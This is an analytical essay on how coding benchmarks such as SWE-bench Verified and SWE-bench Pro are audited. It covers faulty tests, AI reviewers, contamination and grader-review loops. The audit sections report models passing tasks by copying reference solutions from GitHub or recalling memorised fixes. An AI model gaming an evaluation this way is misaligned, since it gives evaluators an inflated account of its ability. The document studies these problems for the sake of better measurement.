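An AI reviewer is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote the tests. Suppose the test writer misreads the description in 10% of tasks. A reviewer that catches nine in ten of these errors leaves 1% of all tasks faulty. If the reviewer misreads half of those descriptions in the same way and catches nine in ten of the other errors, 5.5% of all tasks remain faulty.

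The harm is greater when the graded model also shares the misreading. In the word-count task, the test writer might assume that "The" and "the" are the same word, and the reviewer might agree. A related model that makes the same assumption passes, while one that counts them separately fails, although the description allows both. The models' verdicts would not reveal the problem, because the writer, the reviewer and the successful model all agree.

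Chou and colleagues checked for this kind of favouritism by tracking five models' scores through the filtering. The AI review raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, which did the reviewing, by 7.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7.0 and OpenAI's o3 gained 6.8, so the review gave DeepSeek-R1 little advantage over them. But a DeepSeek model had written the solutions, tests and descriptions before the first measurement, so any advantage from that was already in the scores. Chou and colleagues' conclusion that the overall bias is minimal is therefore stronger than the data support.

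Giving AI reviewers different evidence may help more than using models from different companies. Kwon cites an experiment in which AI systems decided whether to approve risky proposals. Different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of them, whereas a set-up with independent sources approved 22.9%. The estimated effect was 40.9 percentage points for independent sources and 11.3 for different models. The experiment did not involve code review, but the idea is easy to apply there. One reviewer can write a solution from the description alone, and another can run the hidden tests on it. If the solution fails, a person has a concrete result to examine.

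Changing the reviewing model also changes how strict the review is. When Rosset and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager benchmark's older web-task grader, false acceptances fell from 45% to 10%, but false rejections rose from 24% to 44%. A designer who switches models partway through the loop therefore needs to repeat the known-case test.

People make mistakes that a thorough machine review can catch. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 web runs that human annotators for another benchmark had marked as successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a product pictured with a desktop screenshot and chose one with a mobile screenshot. A reviewer can easily miss a detail like this in a long run but can confirm it quickly once someone points it out.

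Models are therefore well suited to searching every task and failed attempt for evidence. People can then check what the models found and decide whether each disputed requirement is fair. They should also label the held-out sample without seeing any model's verdict, because seeing the verdicts could lead them to repeat the models' shared mistakes in the final check.

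## What later audits found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

People screened both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro before release. Later audits still found faults in at least 16% of the tasks in Verified and roughly 30% of those in Pro.

### How developers chose the 500 tasks

In 2024, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks very carefully and used them to test each developer who wanted to take part. The developers had time to study the code and did not need to know the projects beforehand.

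Three developers reviewed each task separately. They rated how underspecified the issue description was and how far the FAIL_TO_PASS tests might reject valid solutions. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. Reviewers could also report any other major fault in a free-text field, and they estimated how long the fix would take a developer.

OpenAI used the most severe of each task's three ratings, so a single rating of 2 on either question removed a task, as did a major fault reported in the free-text field. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some sound ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. That left about 539 tasks for 500 places, so nearly all of them were included. OpenAI included as many as it could of the tasks rated at more than an hour and chose the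 rest at random.

The developers filtered the tasks once rather than refining them repeatedly, because they rated the tasks but never graded models' submissions. Both ratings concerned unfair failures, so reviewers noted overly lenient tests only if they thought to mention them. For the SymPy task about `kernS`, a reviewer rated the test 0 and wrote that it would cover all possible solutions, although its decisive line checks only one expression.

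The filter made the benchmark fairer. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from keeping the easy ones. If Verified's 500 tasks are typical of the tasks that passed the filter, the two figures imply that GPT-4o also solved about 8% of the discarded tasks, so some tasks judged unfair could still be solved.

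### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
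|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests of behaviour the description omits | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

OpenAI used the pylint and SymPy tasks discussed earlier as examples of the two main faults. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks found faulty are about 16% of all 500.

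OpenAI did not sample the other 362 tasks. Overly strict tests are probably rarer among them, because o3 usually passed. Lenient tests may well be more common, since they are easy to pass. An audit that starts from failures is a poor way to find them. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, 16% is a minimum.

Aggarwal and Hu later used two AI judges to check all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, flagging a task only when both judges found its tests too strict. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the judges caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Two thirds of the flags on Verified were for mild cases, in which a test accepts only one of several reasonable choices, such as the exact wording of a message. Even so, the 30 best public entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged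 tasks and 88% of the rest.

If all 1,160 discarded tasks were faulty, and so were 16% of the 539 that were kept, the three reviewers together missed 88 of 1,248 faulty tasks, or 7%. Reviewers working independently would produce that result if each missed about 41% of the faults. Their individual miss rates could be much lower if they tended to overlook the same faults, which seems likely.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports two oversights in the human labels of SWE-bench-style datasets. Reviewers had accepted descriptions whose key information was behind a web link, which a model without internet access cannot open. They had also accepted tests that require an exact error message the description never gives. Several reviewers could plausibly share these oversights, because someone who can follow the link, or has just read the expected message in the test, may not notice that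 the model lacks this information.

### Solutions in the training data

The February audit also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on benchmark tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench's projects are public, and many companies train models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the model recalled the Django parameter `edit_only`, described earlier. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 solutions account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI does not attribute all 31 to memory, and the model might have guessed some of the hidden details.

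OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the description, the tests and the reference solution, and had 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

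All three models reproduced material from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the reference solution to a Django issue when given part of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a code comment from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest, because the fix adds only two lines and the hint gives away part of the idea. A model seems unlikely to guess a comment word for word, though. OpenAI's evidence establishes that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks showed strong contamination, so we can't tell how much this raised their scores.

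*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older benchmarks of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that difference may not come from memorization, since problems that resemble a lot of public code may also be more routine.

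Remembering the original fix helps a model most on faulty tasks, because the model can supply details that an unfair test demands, such as the name `get_annotation`. A capable model could pass a fair task without remembering anything. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen because they knew such details, but it gives no figures.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. The same kind of questioning had produced fewer and milder cases there, and no complete reference solution.

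### How Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro partly to avoid these faults. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with 731 of the tasks made public. The public projects use licences such as the GPL, which make it legally harder to use their code in commercial training. The other tasks are private, including 276 from code that Scale AI bought from startups. Reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

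People rewrote the description of every task in up to three parts. A problem statement explains what is wrong or missing, in the style of a GitHub issue. A list of requirements adds details that the tests check. For example, if a test expects a particular error message, a requirement is supposed to give that message. If the tests call new functions or classes, an interface section names them, which addresses the fault in the pylint task.

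Engineers also built a container for each project. Scale AI ran the tests on the reference solution several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. People then read the FAIL_TO_PASS tests and removed any that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. If no suitable test remained, they dropped the task. A later conference summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a professional engineer who clarifies each task, removes ambiguous tests and confirms that the task is solvable.

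This was more than a filter, because people rewrote the tasks, but the described checks still did not include human grading of models' submissions.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the added details. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description and 8.4% with the problem statement alone, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejections, reasoning that models with less guidance write more varied solutions and the tests accept only a narrow range. That is plausible, but the requirements also specify what to build, and a model without them may leave out something important. Human review of the failed submissions would have distinguished between the two explanations. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some correct solutions may fail the tests.

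The longer descriptions also made new errors possible. For example, the misleading prompt discussed earlier specified the wrong spacing for a table of contents, a detail that a shorter issue might have omitted.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

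In the agent-assisted review, AI agents examined each task several times and could run its tests. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other review, five trained engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They sent disputed or uncertain cases for further review. The review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

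The engineers agreed with 74% of the fault categories that the agent-assisted review had assigned. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports this as agreement in 74% of cases, but the figure measures agreement on the kind of fault, not on whether a task is broken. OpenAI does not give a figure for agreement on whether a task is broken. The totals put it between 57% and 83% of the 286 tasks, depending on how many of the 200 were also among the 249.

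The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. An agent that runs a test and sees it pass may not check whether the description requested anything else. OpenAI concludes that its agent-assisted labels were conservative, which is consistent with this gap and with that review's lower total.

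OpenAI says that "not broken" was never the most common human label for a flagged task, yet the engineers' total of broken tasks leaves out 37 of the 286 flagged. The severity ratings may have decided those cases, but OpenAI does not explain how it combined five engineers' labels into one verdict. It also does not report mixing any sound tasks into the set, which would have shown how often engineers found fault with a sound task when they expected a broken one.

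Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true total is higher if the filter missed any broken ones. Aggarwal and Hu's judges, which examined all 731 tasks, flagged 258 for overly strict tests alone, although 143 of these were mild. The judges' 4% false-alarm rate comes from Verified and may differ on Pro.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it. It did not name a replacement, but called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

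### How a score can exceed 70%

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI reports that the best score had already reached 80.3% (587 of the 731 tasks).

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest possible score without passing a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | At least 56 | At least 105 |
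| Tasks with low-coverage tests | About 30 | About 69 |

So the best model must have passed many broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Low-coverage tests can explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier. But even if the model passed every task with such tests, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the first count, or 36 by the second.

A model can pass an overly strict test if it happens to choose the expected wording, which is more likely when the project uses similar wording elsewhere. Nearly all the top entries on Verified passed a few tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges had flagged, apparently because models tend to make the same choices as the original developers.

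A model can also obtain the original solution, which passes however strict the tests are. Ganhotra quotes release notes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that mention signs of memorised answers in SWE-bench Pro, so the licences did not solve that problem. Copying probably mattered more. Dan and colleagues, who revised the benchmark, report that one leading model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had accounted for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731 tasks.

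They also describe a separate revision, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which blocked access to sites that host code. One model lost 186 passes as a result and gained 15. Dan and colleagues do not connect either case to the model that scored 80.3%, but copying on this scale could easily raise a model's score above the supposed ceiling.

The 70% is therefore an estimate of how much of the benchmark gives trustworthy results, and a higher score does not disprove it. Some of the apparent progress from 23.3% to 80.3% probably came from letting models spend more. OpenAI's 23.3% matches the figure Deng and colleagues give for GPT-5 at medium effort with a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% without it.

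### Replies and other audits

The closest thing to a reply from Scale AI is the revised benchmark by Dan and colleagues, most of whom work there. They cite OpenAI's estimate but count far more affected tasks, and they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 (66%). More than half of those 480, however, had only a fault in the grading files or the environment, such as a script that ran all of a project's tests when it needed only a few.

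Without those tasks and a small miscellaneous group, 212 remain, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the categories do not match exactly. Dan and colleagues include 22 tasks whose instructions gave away part of the solution, which was not one of OpenAI's four main faults. They counted 34 tasks with insufficient tests, closer to the agents' 30 than to the engineers' 69.

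Their results also show that missing information caused many failures. In one task, a model had to list the applications on a Mac and use an application's folder name if it had no readable title. The folder was called `Sample.app`. Two agents reported that name, as instructed, but the test required `Sample`. Once the instruction specified dropping the `.app` ending, all five systems compared solved the task. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired instructions, including 18 for tasks that every earlier set-up had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

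However, the team looked for faulty tasks by examining the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and repaired or dropped those that were unfair to these two models. Tests that are unfair to other models may remain. Claude Opus 5 later came first on the revised benchmark, and this procedure may explain some of its small lead.

OpenAI and Scale AI therefore mostly agree on the old benchmark's faults but not on what to do about them. Dan and colleagues think a repaired version is still useful, particularly for comparing models below the frontier, while OpenAI prefers tasks written for the purpose.

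The SWE-bench team, which worked with OpenAI on Verified in 2024, still presents it on the SWE-bench page as a subset for "reliable evaluation" and says that reviewers ensured the tests were correct. This is hard to reconcile with the February audit. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own systems.

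#### Datacurve's comparison

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, criticised SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times. An AI judge then decided which submissions were correct. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct submissions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's site gives 25% and 8% for SWE-bench Pro.

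These rates are less certain than their decimal places imply. The reference verdicts came from a model, and Datacurve had an interest in the result. The 900 submissions for each benchmark covered only 30 tasks. If the grader's errors on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, those 900 submissions would be equivalent to about 58 independent checks under the formula given earlier.

The rates also cannot hold for every model. If 24% of correct submissions were rejected, a perfect model would score only 76%, but one model had already scored 80.3%. Sampling error or copied solutions could explain the difference. Still, a high rate of false rejection on SWE-bench Pro agrees with what OpenAI, Scale AI, and Aggarwal and Hu found by other methods.

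*TestJack* classified the prompts of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified. In the two tasks it examined in detail, though, DeepSWE's tests did not check the ambiguous behaviour and had accepted every submission, so the unclear prompts had not caused false rejections there. *TestJack*'s finding is therefore compatible with Datacurve's low error rates but does not confirm them.

#### OpenAI's interest

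OpenAI sells coding models and had its own reasons to want a different benchmark. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. After the change, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it passed Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

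OpenAI published its audit the following month. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same week. In China, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported the accusation that OpenAI had rejected the benchmark just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI, and quoted users who compared this to changing the exam paper after losing.

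These interests may have influenced when OpenAI audited the benchmark and how it presented the results. But Scale AI found a similar number of faults despite having reason to defend its benchmark, which is evidence that the faults are real. OpenAI's earlier audit also went partly against its own interests, because OpenAI criticised a benchmark it had helped create and published evidence of contamination in its own model.

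### Publishing an audit trail

Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's counts. OpenAI released the reviewers' labels for SWE-bench in 2024, but Ganhotra points out that it did not publish labels for each task in either of the later audits. Aggarwal and Hu used the 2024 labels to measure how well their AI judges detect overly strict tests, taking 112 discarded tasks on which all three reviewers had objected to the tests. Outside researchers cannot do the same with the 249 tasks that engineers judged broken in SWE-bench Pro.

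Ganhotra proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would have to report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, and which hidden details the tests require. The publisher would also describe the precautions against leaked answers and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is known to be cleaner, the publisher would add a separate score for that part.

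The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 announcement that the model scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it was checked, so readers cannot judge the 4.6-point gain.

A second score, counting only the sound tasks, would have been particularly informative for SWE-bench Pro. Developers could have calculated it from saved results once they knew which tasks were broken. A score much lower than the first would be unexpected and might point to copied or memorised solutions.

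Listing the hidden details is riskier. A public record stating that the pylint test needs a function called `get_annotation` could end up in training data, and future models would then pass the faulty test for the wrong reason. Benchmark maintainers could avoid this by publishing the type of fault in each task and giving the exact names and messages only to auditors.

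## How the loop can hide errors

Agreement between a grader and its reviewers can rise even when the tests have not improved. This can happen when designers fit the tests to the submissions they studied, look for mistakes in only one place, let the reviewers' standard shift, or remove the tasks that caused disputes. Agreement can also fall after release, when a new model writes code unlike anything in the sample.

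### Tests fitted to the reviewed submissions

Suppose a grader's true agreement with reviewers is 85%, and the designers measure it on 100 labelled submissions. The standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 3.6 percentage points.

The designers then try 20 revisions, none of which changes the true agreement, and keep the one that scores highest. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The chosen revision would therefore seem to agree with reviewers almost 92% of the time, nearly 7 points more than it really does.

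In practice the gain is smaller, because all 20 revisions grade the same submissions against the same labels. If the sample happens to be easy, every revision scores well, which doesn't help any one of them to win. Luck can separate two revisions only on submissions where their verdicts differ. Two graders with independent errors would differ on about 25 of the 100, but two versions of the same test suite might differ on 5. If any two revisions differ on a share *d* of *n* submissions, the best of 20 looks better than it is by about

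1.87 × √(*d* / 2*n*),

which is 3 points when *d* is 5%.

This formula accounts only for luck in choosing among revisions. Designers also read the submissions and fix the grading faults these reveal, so the tests can end up closely fitted to those submissions. The invented word-count grader reached 100% agreement this way, but only 85% on new code.

Tests that handle a few known programs correctly may do badly on others. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that checks AI-written tests against thousands of patches for 619 tasks. With the best set-up, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution in 59.29% of tasks, but they also gave the expected result on every other sampled patch in only 9.21%. This second criterion is strict, since one wrong result fails the whole task. The expected results come from the original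 benchmarks' tests.

The usual safeguard is a held-out sample, but it works only while nobody uses its results to make changes. If designers check it after each of 20 revisions and keep the best revision, they get the same false gain as before. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports an experiment on this kind of reuse, in which the code changed and the tests stayed fixed. Two models wrote patches for 449 tasks, received their results on a set of generated tests, and revised the patches. The final patches were then scored in a hidden evaluation.

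| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before | After | GPT-4o, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the visible tests | 229 | 251 | 176 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden evaluation | 50 | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| Passed both | 179 | 187 | 118 | 127 |

Each model gained 22 passes on the visible tests, but only 8 or 9 of those gains were confirmed by the hidden evaluation, so the revisions improved the code much less than the visible tests suggested. Designers who keep revising tests against the same labels can expect a similar gap between apparent and real improvement.

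Tests can also fit the reference solution too closely. *SWE-ABS* adds tests to SWE-bench Verified and uses an AI model to find new tests tied to the reference solution and make them more general. When the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, 53 still had such tests. Rerunning the reference solution can't expose these tests, because it passes them.

### Mistakes that nobody looks for

Errors can stay hidden when reviewers examine only disagreements or the submissions that a strong model unexpectedly failed. If the grader and the reviewers make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the mistake isn't examined. Reviewing failed submissions can find correct solutions that the grader rejected, but not incorrect ones that it accepted.

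Suppose a grader passes 140 of 200 submissions and fails 60. Reviewers read the 60 failures and find that 15 are correct, so the designers loosen the tests until those 15 pass. Agreement between the grader and the reviewers on those 60 submissions rises from 75% to 100%. If 14 of the original 140 passes were wrong, they still pass, because nobody has reviewed them and loosening a test can't turn a pass into a failure. The looser tests may also pass incorrect new submissions that the original tests would have failed.

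Researchers found false acceptances of this kind in SWE-bench Verified by running tests that the projects already had. SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, the researchers ran every test file in the project on each of the 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three AI tools. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference solution passed. To exclude unreliable tests, they reran the deciding ones 20 times on the reference solution. They also ignored tests that concern only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces.

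| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed the full test suite | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

These are the 68 wrong patches mentioned earlier in the discussion of error rates. A review of failed submissions would have missed all of them.

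The full test suite also missed errors. The researchers had a language model write tests on which a patch and the reference solution behave differently, and found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches. The projects' own tests had missed the difference in 215 of these patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify what the code should do. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed the full test suite.

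The researchers estimate from this sample that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, counting only the clear cases. If all the undecided cases were wrong too, the figure would be almost 31%.

One of the 22 shows how a reviewer could agree with a bad verdict. A SymPy user reports that, with automatic evaluation off, creating a point with coordinates 1 and 2 crashes with a message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. CodeStory's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. The user's example now works and the tests pass, so a reviewer who tries the example will probably accept the patch. But with evaluation off, SymPy now also accepts points with imaginary coordinates.

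Many submissions can share the same error that the tests miss. For a Django task in *SWE-ABS*, 25 accepted patches pass a database password to another program without converting it to text, which fails if the password is a number. The original test uses only a text password, and a reviewer might well check only that case too.

A second reading of the same code may repeat the first mistake, so reviewers need new evidence. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Automatically generated tests raised doubts about 16 of them. Closer inspection showed that 10 of those 16 labels were wrong and the other 6 were right.

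Reviewers should also see cases that nobody has questioned, because checking only flagged cases can reveal false alarms but not missed errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of language models to audit SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks for coding agents, for tests whose expected result neither the task description nor the project's code determines. Two of the researchers then checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample included 30 controls that the models had not flagged. One researcher judged 3 of the controls to be undetermined and the other judged 1, so the audit had probably missed a few. They also reviewed 15 patches that the models had called false acceptances; one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

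The same project turned its confirmed false acceptances into 493 new tests. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, along with every patch that the models had not labelled a false acceptance. This rule protects correct patches from overly strict tests. But if both model families mistake a wrong patch for a correct one, the rule also discards any test that exposes the fault, because the patch fails it.

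### A human standard that moves towards the machine

Agreement also rises if the reviewers change their verdicts to match the grader's. Anchoring can cause this within a single review. Over several rounds, reviewers may change their idea of what counts as correct.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs and chooses automatic checks that match the user's grades. In the standard task, a model had to pick out the names mentioned in 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but they discovered many of them only by grading, a problem the researchers called criteria drift.

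Some participants added a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. If an automatic check had been accepting such outputs all along, its agreement with these two people would have risen even though the check had not changed.

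Shankar and colleagues do not treat all drift as a fault. One participant said of whether to allow names taken from hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Shankar and colleagues compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing the common errors, and they question whether criteria ever settle completely. They also suggest reassessing earlier outputs after changing a criterion. Consistency alone does not guarantee good labels, since one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output only to match earlier grades.

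Code reviewers have a clearer standard than these participants did, because a benchmark task comes with a written description. A reviewer may notice only at the tenth submission that the word-count description has no rule for tied words. That reviewer has learned something true about the task and should correct the earlier labels. A reviewer who began to excuse crashes for large *k* because so many submissions crash would have no such justification, since the description already covers that case.

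To tell learning from unwanted drift, designers can give the submissions whose labels changed to an experienced programmer who has not taken part in the loop. The programmer sees the task description and the code, but not the old labels or the grader's verdicts. If the programmer mostly agrees with the new labels, the reviewers probably learned something. If the programmer agrees with the old ones, the reviewers' standard has moved towards the grader's.

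#### When a model edits the standard

A later paper, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger version of the problem when models revise a rubric. It used reports on security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were right. A hand-written rubric passed 97% of the correct reports. After a model reviewed the rubric for ambiguity and gaps, the revised rubric passed 6%, because the model had added requirements that the task never stated, such as advice on how to fix each weakness.

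The model also removed checks that had come from human labels. In one rubric, such a check failed any report that left out a real risk. The model deleted it as "vague", and the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

Overall accuracy can hide this damage, as with the lopsided samples discussed earlier. One model-written rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones, yet it would still be 89% accurate on a sample where 90% of reports are flawed. Designers who validate a grader mainly on planted faults could easily mistake such a rubric for a good one.

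Making a rubric clearer may also make model judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges apply the same rubrics, then asked one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, to rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.069. Their rank correlation with human experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to +0.021). On two other datasets, neither measure met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance for an effect.

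In the experiment's control condition, rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced little of the gain, so choosing the disputed clauses did increase consensus, but not on the human answer. Neither of these papers tested code, where running a program can settle some disputes. But a team that replaced human reviewers with a panel of models could see agreement rise every round without getting any closer to what people would say.

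### Dropping the disputed tasks

If reviewers disagree with the automatic grade on 15 of 100 tasks, with one submission per task, the designer can reach 100% agreement by deleting those 15 tasks. This doesn't improve the remaining tests, and new tasks written in the same way would presumably cause disagreements about as often as the original 100 did.

Some tasks should be removed, but disputed cases can make up a large part of a sample. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments on each. All five judgments agreed for 118 patches. A benchmark that kept only the unanimous cases would lose 38% of its patches, and the remaining ones would be easier to judge than the work the benchmark was meant to represent.

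Leaving out undecided cases can also change a result substantially. In the hand-checked sample from SWE-bench Verified, 22 of 77 patches (29%) were certainly wrong. Excluding the 51 undecided patches would make that 22 of 26, or 85%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of all 77 that were wrong, and readers need the wrong, undecided and total counts to see why.

*SWE-ABS* lets readers directly compare leaving tasks out with repairing them. The researchers calculated their results once without the 53 tasks whose new tests fitted the reference solution too closely, and again after revising or removing those tests.

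| | 53 tasks left out | 53 tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted patches that the new tests rejected | 1,683 | 2,184 |
| Average fall in score | 11.22 points | 14.56 points |
| Correlation between old and new rankings | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Both averages are shares of all 500 tasks. The 53 tasks are about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 501 of the rejections, or 23%. The original tests may have been especially weak on these tasks, and dropping the tasks would then hide many false acceptances. Or the repaired tests may still be too strict, and some of the 501 patches would then be correct. Human verdicts on a sample of the 501 would show which is true. Until then, the choice between dropping and repairing these tasks changes the average score by more than 3 points.

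The simplest check is to report agreement twice, once on the tasks that remain and once with every dropped task counted as a disagreement. If designers drop 50 of 500 tasks and a grader agrees with reviewers on 96% of the remaining 450, the second figure is 86.4%. This figure is pessimistic, but designers can't raise it by dropping tasks. Designers should also compare the dropped tasks with the rest for difficulty, project and type of work. If most of the dropped tasks were long feature requests, for example, the benchmark now provides less evidence about that type of work.

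Heavy deletion can also make agreement meaningless. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time, and their kappa is undefined.

### New models and old agreement

An agreement figure describes how a grader performs on a particular set of submissions. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct submissions written in a familiar style and 30% of those written in an unfamiliar one. If older models use the unfamiliar style for 5% of their correct submissions, the false rejection rate is 3.4%. For a new model that uses it for 40% of its correct submissions, the rate is 13.2%. Rerunning the same tests on the old sample would still give 3.4%.

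*Patch correctness in automated program repair* offers some evidence of this. It describes a method for judging a patch by how much it changes the way a program runs, on the assumption that a good repair should barely alter runs that already worked. The method rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches from repair programs and none of the 29 correct ones, but it also rejected 16 of 194 patches (8.2%) by human developers. It could reject a valid repair because the repair changed the program's flow.

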